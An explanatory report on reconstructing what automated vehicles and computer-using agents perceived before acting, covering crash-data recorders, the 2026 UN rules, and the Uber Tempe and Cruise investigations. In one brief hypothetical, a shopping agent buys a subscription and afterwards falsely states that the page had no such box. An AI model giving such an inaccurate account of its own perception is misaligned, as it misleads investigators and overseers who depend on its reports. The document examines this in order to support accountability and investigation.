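# Reconstructing what robots, automated vehicles and computer-using agents perceived before they acted

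## What an agent perceived, and four ways to find out

Automated vehicles, robots and some software agents choose their actions from camera images, other sensor readings or pictures of a computer screen. When one of them crashes or clicks the wrong button, investigators have to work out what information reached the system, what it computed from that information, and whether that computation led to the action. The *perceptual basis* of an action is the information that the agent had and used when it chose that action. Investigators can ask a human driver about this, but with a machine they depend on what its makers chose to record and on how its software works.

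In a thought experiment called the Molly problem, a young girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving vehicle with nobody in it hits her. There are no eyewitnesses. What should happen next? The Autonomous Drivers Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised the story for a focus group on automated driving at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* presents it as an alternative to the trolley problem, which asks whom a runaway vehicle should hit when it cannot spare everyone. The Molly problem begins after the collision. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the focus group, explained in Swissinfo's *On the road to regulating self-driving cars* that the group wanted people to think about what information matters for justifying and recording what happened. According to ITU's *Automated driving safety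 data protocol* (2021), the story deliberately leaves out the light, the speed and where Molly came from so that respondents consider the many ways such a crash could happen. The same report compares the story to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle struck in Tempe, Arizona.

Matthias Uhl and Sebastian Krügel of the Munich university worked with the Alliance to turn the story into an online survey. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022) gives the answers from 11 to 20 October 2020. "Recall" here means someone can later retrieve the information from the car's software.

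| Would you expect the software to recall… | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether it detected Molly | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| when it detected her | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| whether it detected her as a human | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| when it detected her as a human | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| when it identified the risk of a collision | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| whether it took mitigating action | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| what mitigating action it took | 96% | 3% | 1% |

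Respondents wanted much the same for near misses (88%), and 72% would prohibit driving by software that lacks this kind of recall. ITU's table gives no sample size. AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*, an article from ITU's programme on uses of AI, mentions 300 responses from members of the public by the time of a panel discussion at its 2020 summit. The figures Krügel quoted in that discussion agree with the table to within a percentage point, so the table is very probably based on those responses or a few more. ITU invited anyone who visited its web page to take part. The respondents were therefore people interested enough in self-driving cars to fill in a questionnaire, and the percentages can't be taken as a poll of the general public.

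Still, the equipment fell well short of these expectations. Balcombe told the same panel that the "black boxes" of automated cars showed only whether a human or the system was in control, or whether there had been a request to hand over. Asking whether the software detected Molly "as a human" also assumes that it assigned her to a category, which some driving systems never explicitly do. Even complete answers to the questions in the table would not necessarily show whether detecting Molly affected what the car did next.

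### From the scene to the report

Molly's story fits many different failures. To tell them apart, it helps to follow the information along a chain of six links.

The *actual scene* is the road, room or web page as it really was. The *captured input* is the raw camera frame, sensor reading or screenshot as the system first recorded it. The *delivered input* is what the model receives, usually after software has scaled down, cropped or compressed the captured input, or dropped older frames, to save space. The *internal representation* is what the system computes from the delivered input. It may be a readable list of detected objects or only the activations of a neural network, which are the numbers its units pass to one another. *Use in the action* is the representation's effect on the choice of action. The *perception report* is the agent's own statement, in words or structured fields, of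 what it sees or saw.

An error can enter at any of these links, as Molly's crash and a made-up online purchase illustrate. In the purchase, a user tells an agent to buy one printer cartridge. The checkout page has a ticked box for a monthly subscription, and the agent places the order with the box still ticked. Each row below describes a different possible error.

| Link | The car hits Molly | The agent buys a subscription |
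|---|---|---|
| Actual scene | A parked van hides Molly until she is a metre from the bumper. | The shop labels the box "Faster checkout" and puts the terms on another page. |
| Captured input | Low sun washes out the camera frame. | The browser takes the screenshot before the page has drawn the box. |
| Delivered input | Software shrinks the frame until Molly covers a handful of pixels. | Software shrinks the screenshot until the tick is a grey smudge. |
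| Internal representation | The detector labels her a litter bin. | The model takes the ticked box for an empty one. |
| Use in the action | The detector registers a pedestrian, but the planning software discards her as a false alarm. | The model registers the tick, but heads for the order button as it would on any checkout page. |
| Perception report | The system later describes an empty road, although it had registered a pedestrian. | The agent later states that the page had no such box. |

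The failures in the first five rows look alike from outside, because in each one the car does not brake or the order goes through. But the repairs differ greatly, as does the question of who is to blame. A better detector would not help with the van, for example, nor would a better camera stop software from discarding a correct detection. A false perception report after the event does not cause a crash, but it makes the investigator look at the wrong link.

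Accident researchers already use coarser categories. TRL, a British transport research organisation, relays a suggestion to classify safety events by whether the automated driving system (ADS) made an error of perception, decision or action. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. The glare, the shrunken frame and the litter bin would all count as errors of perception under this scheme, but someone reconstructing the event needs to distinguish them because the evidence for each is in a different place.

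### Where the representation sits in three kinds of system

How much of the chain an investigator can read depends on the design of the agent.

The traditional design for automated driving, the modular stack, splits the work among separate programs. Perception software finds and classifies what is around the car, prediction software estimates where each thing will go, a planner picks a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking. The perception software gives the other programs what is essentially a list of objects. A companion ITU specification, also titled *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), proposes a standard format for such lists. An entry can hold an identifier, the time of measurement, position, velocity, acceleration, size, the sensors involved, a confidence value and a class, with sub-classes as specific as "road worker" or "first responder".

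If a car kept such entries, an investigator could answer the questions about Molly directly by looking for an object at her position, reading off when it first appeared, and checking its class. However, the format requires only the time and the horizontal position. The class is optional, so an entry could comply with the format and still not show whether the software classified her as human.

The list is part of what engineers call the car's world model. ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023) defines a world model as an abstract digital representation of the physical world in space and time, on which the software bases its decisions. Under ITU's proposal, each manufacturer would convert its own world model into the common format. An investigator would therefore read a converted version of the model,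 and the conversion is another step that can lose information.

*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists engineering drawbacks of modular stacks, including errors that accumulate from module to module and poor scaling to rare situations. But the boundaries between modules help investigators, who can examine each one.

**Vision-language-action models.** A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that turns images and an instruction into movements of a vehicle or robot. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the typical form as

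$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$$

Here $x$ is everything the model receives at time $t$: typically images from six to eight cameras, sometimes laser measurements of distance, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the vehicle's speed and steering angle. $F$ is a large model for images and text, with parameters $\theta$ learned in training, that combines these inputs into one large array of numbers. The action head $H$ converts that array into the action $a_t$, which may be a series of points for the car to pass through or direct commands for steering, throttle and brake. Some heads produce the action as text or coded symbols. Others compute the action's numerical values directly, score a set of candidate paths, or start from random noise and refine it into a path.

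This formula contains no list of objects. If the pixels that show Molly changed the car's path, they did so through a great many activations, none of them labeled "pedestrian". The software may have no stored fact to retrieve, but an investigator might infer one from the computation.

Actual designs are more mixed than the formula. *ExploreVLA* (2026) describes EMMA, which performs object detection and planning in one model, and Alpamayo-R1, which combines its predicted path with a written chain of causes. Hu and colleagues also describe "dual-system" designs, in which a slower model gives guidance to a separate planner, and investigators can inspect what is handed over. Written reasoning seems to offer investigators the most, and Hu and colleagues count interpretability among the attractions of VLAs. But *RAF-VLA* (2026) notes that compressing a scene into language can leave out fine visual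 detail that matters for planning. A sentence that never mentions Molly is therefore weak evidence that the network did not register her.

**Computer-using agents.** A computer-using agent is an AI model that operates software by reading its screen or interface structure and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A controlling program takes a screenshot, usually scales it down, and sends it to the model with the user's instruction and some of the earlier steps. The model returns one action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates or text to type. The program converts any coordinates back to the full-size screen, performs the action, waits, and takes the next screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the program stops it.

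To click "Place order", the model has to match its intention to the right part of the screenshot, which researchers call *grounding*. If grounding fails, the model can read the page correctly and still click the wrong place. In long tasks, the program may also remove old screenshots to make room, so at the twentieth step the model may be working from its own earlier remark about a page rather than the page itself.

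Some agents also receive the interface structure, a text listing of the page's buttons, boxes and fields. It resembles a car's object list, but it is part of the model's input, compiled by the browser or operating system. It may correctly show that a box is ticked while the model proceeds as though the box were empty.

### Recording, replaying, attributing, asking

**Logging** means saving information as it passes along the chain. For automated driving on motorways, UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs events such as the system's activation, its requests that a human take over, and emergency manoeuvres. It does not log what the system perceived, so camera frames and object lists have to come from other recordings, if the maker keeps any. A computer-using agent's controlling program can save screenshots, messages and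 clicks. Logs can cover the captured input, the delivered input, the action and any perception report, if someone decided beforehand to keep them. The internal representation is easy to log when it is an explicit list. A VLA's activations could also be stored, but there are very many of them and nobody can simply read them. Storage limits also force choices in modular systems. ITU's specification saves bandwidth and space by concentrating on the output of the perception software, and someone who has the object list without the camera frames can see that it contains a litter bin but cannot check what stood there. A log that shows a detection followed by braking does not establish that the detection was used in the action, because the car might have braked for something else.

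**Replay** means running the agent, or part of it, again on recorded inputs. It requires the delivered input and the same version of the software. In a modular stack, an investigator can run the detector alone to see whether it outputs the litter bin again. Replay covers the stretch from delivered input to action, and it can regenerate internal representations that nobody saved. To test whether the agent used part of the input in its action, the investigator changes that part and sees whether the action changes. In this *counterfactual replay*, they might paint Molly out of the frames or remove the tick from the box. If the car follows the same path with and without her, her image made no difference to its path, whatever the detector registered. Replay cannot recover a frame that the recorder missed. Exact repetition is also hard if the software makes random choices or its maker has since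 replaced the model.

**Attribution** methods score how much each part of the input contributed to an action. One family covers up a part of the image and measures the effect. If $f(x)$ is the strength of the braking command for image $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the same image with patch $i$ covered, then the score of the patch is

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Suppose the command is 0.8 with Molly's patch visible and 0.1 with it covered. The patch scores 0.7, and a map of all the scores is bright where she stands. This amounts to a counterfactual replay for every patch. Other methods avoid the many runs by using the network's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Attribution connects the delivered input with the action, so it gives evidence about what the network used, even if the network has no object list. It reveals little about how the network represented that input,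 since a bright spot on Molly is compatible with "child", "obstacle" or no category at all. A map can also look persuasive but misrepresent the network. The degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the action is its *faithfulness*.

**Perception reports** come from the agent itself. An investigator asks it what was on the screen, or its designers have it fill in fields such as "box ticked: yes/no" before each step. This approach takes the fewest resources, needs no access to the inside of the model, and gives an answer in the terms people care about. However, it gives direct access to only the last link of the chain. Any claims in the report about the representation or the reason for the action need checking against logs, replays or attribution. If the model writes its description first and then uses that text as an input when computing the action, the description may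 have influenced the action. An account requested afterwards is a new output, which the model may produce after the controlling program has deleted the screenshot.

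## What automated vehicles must record

Many cars carry an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of crash data, such as speed and braking. *UN Regulation No 160* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) excludes audio and video from this data. The EDR also holds no perception data, so it cannot show whether a car detected anybody.

In many of the collisions that matter here, the EDR saves nothing at all. It starts saving when an impact changes the car's speed by more than a threshold, usually 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when a restraint such as an airbag fires. Suppose a car of mass $M$ travelling at speed $v$ hits a pedestrian of mass $m$ and carries her along. By conservation of momentum, the car loses

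$$\Delta v = v\,\frac{m}{M+m}$$

A 1,800 kg car that hits a 30 kg child at 40 km/h loses less than 0.7 km/h. The collision with Molly, the girl in ITU's thought experiment, would therefore be far below the threshold for setting off the recorder. A bonnet that springs up to protect pedestrians can also set it off, but many cars don't have one. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of TRL's work for the UK Department for Transport, likewise warns that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may leave no EDR record.

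Regulators are improving the EDR. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues papers on vehicle rules, lists a new version due in March 2027. In March 2026 the UN working group on recorders chose ten samples a second for the new version instead of two. Industry objected to the burden, and regulators answered that accident reconstruction needed the detail. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between samples at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one. The higher rate helps show how the car moved, but capturing what the car perceived requires a different recorder.

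### Flags, a trigger and a window of data

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs activations, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres as time-stamped flags, and can also flag a collision or a severe fault. The IEEE standard *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2023) defines the DSSAD by these flags. It applies to automation Levels 3 to 5, from systems that still need a human to take over on request to systems that can drive anywhere.

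A flag takes up very little memory and can establish whether the ADS or a person was driving. Chen and Hynd explain that in Great Britain, if the record shows the ADS was in control, the company authorised to answer for it would be legally liable, rather than the person on board. But an investigator of Molly's crash would learn little more from flags alone than that the system was driving and hit something.

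Newer DSSAD designs also record time-series data, which are measurements taken many times a second around a triggering event such as a collision. Because the series starts before the trigger, the vehicle must continuously store recent data in temporary memory, overwriting the oldest. At the trigger, the recorder saves the last few seconds and keeps recording for a few more. Regulators can then compare what the car did with what its maker said it would do.

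The trigger determines which events leave a detailed record. Collisions are the obvious choice, and Chen and Hynd describe the DSSAD as designed to include those with pedestrians and cyclists. Near misses are a harder case, for which the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres from a cyclist and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists several versions of this proposal from late 2025, along with a position paper from the European suppliers' association CLEPA and the international carmakers' organisation OICA. In March 2026 the UN group was still discussing near misses as part of a second phase. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group called in its notes for clearer concepts and a clearer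 account of what such records would add to safety.

A time-to-collision trigger also has a weakness if the car calculates time to collision from its own list of detected objects. A car that never detected Molly would calculate no time to collision for her, so the trigger would not fire even if the car passed within a few centimetres of her. Someone investigating perception would want to see this kind of near miss.

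### The 2026 UN rules

The UN's new rules for automated driving come in two closely related texts, both of which require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). There are two texts because countries check vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before its maker sells it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

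Their time-series data fall into four groups, which correspond to different links in the chain from scene to action.

| Data | Place in the chain | What an investigator can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual images | Captured input | Whether Molly was visible to the camera | Whether the model received the same pixels |
| Detected objects | Internal representation | Whether and when the system registered something at her position | Whether the detection affected the action |
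| Requested actions | Result of the decision | When the system asked for braking or steering | Why it asked then and not earlier |
| Vehicle motion | Action as carried out | Whether the car did what the system requested | What the request responded to |

Requested actions and vehicle motion are most useful together. If the ADS requested full braking two seconds before the impact and the car did not slow down, the investigator should look at the brakes. If the ADS made no request, the fault lies in an earlier step, which the other two groups help to identify.

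The draft nearly went through with a recording interval for images but a blank in the field for whether makers had to record them. A correction of 16 April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, filled in "Mandatory" and gave the interval as 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the triggering event. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 97 metres in the 7 seconds before the event. A severe crash may cut the power before the 7 seconds after it are over, and the working group had agreed wording on power and communication failures in February.

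The final text of Regulation 185, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, includes the correction. In May, the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted an amendment with "Mandatory" in the table. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the June version contains GRVA's changes, including those to the data recording specifications. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) then adopted the text at its session of 22 to 26 June.

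Regulation 185 is not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, which opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. The formal notice is a better guide to the date than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which predicted entry into force in roughly one month.

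*UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the date the global regulation was adopted. The regulation binds no one until countries write it into their own law. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party should begin a national process to adopt some or all of the text. A party that decides it cannot do so tells WP.29 why in writing. Neither text therefore requires any car on the road today to store images and object data.

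### Object lists or pictures

The four groups came out of a long disagreement about the minimum data needed. TRL and the UK government held that an object list shows only the system's interpretation of the scene. If the detector missed Molly, the list would look the same as one from an empty road. An investigator needs data that did not pass through the detector, and a camera image is the most readily available candidate.

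Germany and the European Commission pressed for object data. GlobalAutoRegs catalogues German comments on the recording of "objects" from March 2025, a Commission proposal on object-related data from later that month, and a joint proposal from May. There is also a good argument for their side. An image of Molly in clear view proves that the camera captured her, but an investigator needs the software's output to know whether the software registered her. Many cars also have radar or laser sensors, which may have registered something that is invisible in the image, and an object list that combines all the sensors could include it.

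Neither type of data can replace the other, and the UN group ended up with both. In February 2026 the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK submitted joint amendments on "detected objects" and on the precision of the data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group approved definitions for detected objects at its session that month, two months before the correction on images.

To set its own minimum, TRL listed what automated vehicles could record and asked collision investigators which items were "must haves" and which were "nice to haves". It then drafted a specification for each priority item and checked it against existing standards. Chen and Hynd say the aim was to balance understanding the incident with limiting the overhead for manufacturers. TRL asks for up to 10 seconds of data before and after the trigger, which is longer than the 7 seconds the UN settled on for images.

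TRL's minimum also leaves out planning data, such as the paths that the software considered and rejected. Makers organise their planning software in very different ways, so a common format would be hard to write, and investigators can infer part of the decision from the objects and the requested actions. But if the object list contains a pedestrian and the system did not request braking, investigators cannot tell why from the record. The software may have predicted that she would stop at the kerb, treated the detection as a false alarm, or failed to pass it on in time.

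Industry's main objection is to the amount of data. In *Shaping the standard*, CLEPA welcomed the new rules but warned that requirements to keep excessive or non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and slow down compliance. It did not say which data it considered non-essential.

As a rough calculation, assume that a car has eight cameras and saves ten frames a second from each for 14 seconds, at 200 kilobytes a frame. That comes to 1,120 frames and about 224 megabytes. A list of 50 objects at 100 bytes each, saved at the same rate, comes to 0.7 megabytes. The images take up about 300 times as much space as the object list, but still less than a few minutes of high-quality phone video. Because collisions are rare, storage is a weak reason to leave the images out of collision records. Storage is a stronger objection to near-miss triggers, which could fire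 many times a day in a large fleet, and to long retention periods. The temporary memory also has to run all the time and survive a crash.

The details may change again. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group on automated driving has listed the DSSAD among existing items that need amendment or improvement.

### A collision on a motorway at night

TRL wrote worked scenarios, one of them set on a motorway at night, to show the UN group why each item was necessary. A collision in that setting, with made-up details, shows how much each type of data contributes.

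An automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on an unlit motorway. A broken-down car stands in its lane without lights. The automated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but too late, and hits the other car at 18 metres per second (65 km/h). The impact is the trigger, at time zero.

| Time before impact | Distance to the stopped car | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 291 m | TRL's longest window would open |
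| 8.6 s | 250 m | The car passes a lit sign that warns of an obstruction |
| 7 s | 201 m | The UN window for images opens |
| 4 s | 111 m | An object of unknown class appears on the list |
| 1.8 s | 45 m | Its class changes to "vehicle" |
| 1.7 s | 42 m | The ADS requests full braking |
| 1.5 s | 36 m | The car begins to slow down |

The flags show that the ADS was driving, had issued no takeover request and had logged no fault. This helps greatly in determining who is legally responsible, but it does not explain the delay.

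Records of vehicle motion and requested actions let the investigator rule out a brake fault, because the car began to slow 0.2 seconds after the request and then braked hard. From 30 metres per second, the car needs about 56 metres to stop, plus 6 metres for the delay in the brakes, so the ADS had to request braking at least 62 metres away. It requested braking at 42 metres, about 0.7 seconds too late.

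The object list shows that the system detected something in its lane while there was still ample room to stop, but requested braking only 2.3 seconds later, a tenth of a second after the object's class changed to "vehicle". This suggests that the software did not treat an object of unknown class as a reason for full braking. Confirming this would require planning data, because a clearer sensor reading at that moment might have caused both the change of class and the request.

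The investigator needs the images to judge whether 111 metres was a reasonable distance for a first detection, because the object list would be the same whether the detector was slow or the stopped car was too dark to see any earlier. If the car's reflectors are plainly visible in the frames from 200 metres onwards, the camera captured the evidence three seconds before the detector produced an entry, and the detector needs attention as well as the planner. If the frames are black until the headlights reach the car at about 110 metres, the detector responded almost at once.

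Even the images need careful interpretation at night, because a saved frame may have been compressed more heavily than the frame the detector received, and compression tends to damage dim detail first. A black patch in the saved frame is therefore weak evidence that the detector's frame had no detail there. The warning sign falls within TRL's 10-second window but outside the UN's 7-second one, so under the UN rules an investigator might never learn from the images that the car had passed it.

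### Publishing the world model

A triggered recorder keeps only a few seconds of data. ITU's proposal for a common format would instead have vehicles publish their world model as they drive, and separate safety software could read it.

ITU took the vocabulary from an existing European data dictionary for messages between vehicles. One set of fields describes the vehicle itself, including its speed, heading, acceleration, steering angle and position in the lane. Another set describes other road users, with entries like those in an object list. A car that already exchanges such messages could use much of the same vocabulary for safety monitoring.

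The proposal uses Zenoh, an open-source messaging system, to transport data. The driving software publishes its world model, and the safety assessment software subscribes to it. The assessment software can also query data where they are stored, which avoids sending everything over the network. The assessment software could run on the same computer as the driving software, on separate hardware in the car, at a nearby network site or in a data centre. ITU wanted to leave that choice to national regulators.

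Software that receives the world model could check ordinary driving by calculating how close the car came to each pedestrian and picking out near misses. ITU limits the specification to monitoring after the event, and the group left the metrics and thresholds for judging safety to later work.

This has the same weakness as an object list, on a larger scale. The assessment software receives only the driving software's model of the road. If the car fails to detect Molly and passes within centimetres of her, its published world model shows an empty road, and the assessment software cannot calculate how close the car came to her. A regulator who compared fleets by such figures could even rate a fleet with poor detection as safer, because it would report fewer close encounters. Detecting these misses would require independent evidence, such as camera images or reports from other vehicles.

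ITU presented the focus group's results to GRVA in January 2023. In August 2025 ITU's work programme still listed the proposed recommendation as "under study", with a target date of 2025.

### Networks without an object list

Object data and a published world model can be recorded only if the driving software represents objects explicitly, and an end-to-end network, such as a VLA, may never do so. Regulators recognised this difficulty before they finished the rules, since the European Commission submitted a paper on the DSSAD for end-to-end systems in March 2025. They were still working on it in 2026, when Japan gathered comments from governments and industry on how the rules should treat such systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists explainability and root cause analysis among the topics.

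For a network of this type, the DSSAD can still save flags, images, requested actions and vehicle motion. In the motorway collision, the investigator would know that the ADS requested braking at 42 metres, and could judge from the frames when the stopped car became visible. The entries at 111 and 45 metres would be missing, so the investigator could not tell from the record whether the network had detected the stopped car early and responded weakly, or had detected it only at the last moment. A small reduction in speed at 100 metres might suggest an early response, but a slight bend or a change in the road surface could also explain it.

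A maker could fill the gap by running a separate detector alongside the driving network and saving the detector's list of objects. The record would then look complete, but the list would only show what the detector found. If the driving network does not use that list, an entry for the stopped car is no evidence that the network detected the car.

Some makers instead train the driving network itself to also output a list of objects, computed from the same internal activations that feed the action. Such a list is better evidence because it shows that the network had information about the stopped car, but it does not show that the network used that information to choose its path. The part of the network that computes the path may draw on other activations, so the network could list a vehicle at 111 metres and still plan a path straight through it.

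## Reconstructing perception after driving crashes

An Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental ADS was controlling the car, a Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat. Uber was still developing the system, so the car recorded far more than the new UN rules will require. It kept continuous video and sensor readings, the software's classifications of objects, and the paths it predicted for them.

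### The Tempe crash, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. The table below is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light. "Other" was the software's class for unknown objects.

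| Time before impact | Speed | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | None |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
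| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | None |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Steering plan no longer works; ADS withholds braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
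| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her from then on, but until the last second and a half it did not predict that she would enter the car's lane. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and a "goal" that depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along it. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as fixed in place.

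Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. A single position does not reveal a speed or a direction, so after each new label the software usually treated Herzberg as stationary again. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. The positions the software discarded would have shown this sideways movement.

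The lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had held long enough for the software to use some history again, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle. Classifying her continuously as a pedestrian would have helped. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks either, but it could predict a crossing path from their observed speed.

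The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to her crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that did not account for jaywalking. That explains why the software didn't predict a crossing path for her better than it explains the missing label, since the software evidently could classify people as pedestrians outside crosswalks. The log shows which labels the classifier produced, but not why her sensor readings led it to label her a vehicle or a bicycle.

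From NTSB's figures one can work out roughly when it became too late to stop. The ADS could not brake harder than $a = 7$ m/s² or increase its braking faster than $j = 5$ m/s³. From a speed $v$, its shortest stopping distance was therefore

$$d = \frac{va}{j} - \frac{a^3}{6j^2} + \frac{1}{2a}\left(v - \frac{a^2}{2j}\right)^2$$

At 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second), this comes to about 42 metres, and the car was that far away about 2.2 seconds before the impact. So for more than three seconds after first detecting Herzberg, the ADS could still have stopped the car in time. The car was about 22 metres from her when the ADS first predicted that she would be fully in its path.

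Uber had deliberately programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the software would only alert the operator and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

### Why the Tempe log could settle the matter

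The car's video alone might have led someone to conclude, wrongly, that Herzberg appeared out of the dark too late for the car to stop. She becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact in the video from both the fleet-monitoring camera and the ADS's own forward camera. The radar had detected her 3.6 seconds earlier, and investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably more than the video showed.

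The car also slowed slightly between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before the impact. According to the log, the ADS had decided 3.6 seconds before the impact to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. The speed record alone is misleading, because the slowing looks like a cautious reaction to an object ahead.

The log linked each classification to a predicted path and a planned action, so investigators could trace the failure to the steps between detecting Herzberg and braking. The log's data on vehicle motion also matched separate recordings from Volvo's control modules, but this check did not cover the classifications. Uber's system had switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance functions, so the module that would have recorded their activity was empty. NTSB relied on data and a playback that Uber supplied to determine what the software perceived.

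Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, which kept an object's tracking history when its class changed. According to NTSB, Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. If so, the sensor readings contained enough information to recognise a pedestrian in time. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of keeping the tracking history, because Uber had changed many other things.

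### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then set off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two firms' reports. Time zero in the table is when the taxi itself hit the pedestrian.

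| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 s | The software predicts that she will cross the taxi's lane; the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car could meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 s | The other car hits her, in view of the taxi's camera |
| −2.0 s | Continuous tracking of her ends |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
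| −0.3 s | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the movement and the left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 s | The software treats the wheel slip as a fault and begins to stop the taxi |
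| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest |

According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. This fits the taxi's approach to the junction, but its software stopped tracking the pedestrian continuously two seconds before the taxi hit her, and then recognised her only intermittently. The taxi braked in response to what the software called "occupied space", an unclassified obstacle that it treated as a possible person. An investigator who saw only a pedestrian on the object list, followed by braking, would have wrongly concluded that the taxi braked because it had recognised a pedestrian.

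Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* relays another of Exponent's conclusions, that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. But according to Exponent's own figures, braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane would have avoided contact. Koopman also argues that a pedestrian stuck in traffic in the next lane was reason enough for caution.

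The taxi moved off because its software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that should reduce the risk of another crash. The software judged the type of collision from its tracking of objects just before the impact, when the pedestrian was so close that the taxi's body hid much of her from the lidar. An error in the taxi's map also contributed to the decision to move.

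The wide-angle camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The camera images therefore contained strong evidence of a person under the car, but the software never turned it into an object that the planning software could take into account. Even when the taxi finally stopped, it was responding to wheel slip, and without that fault it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

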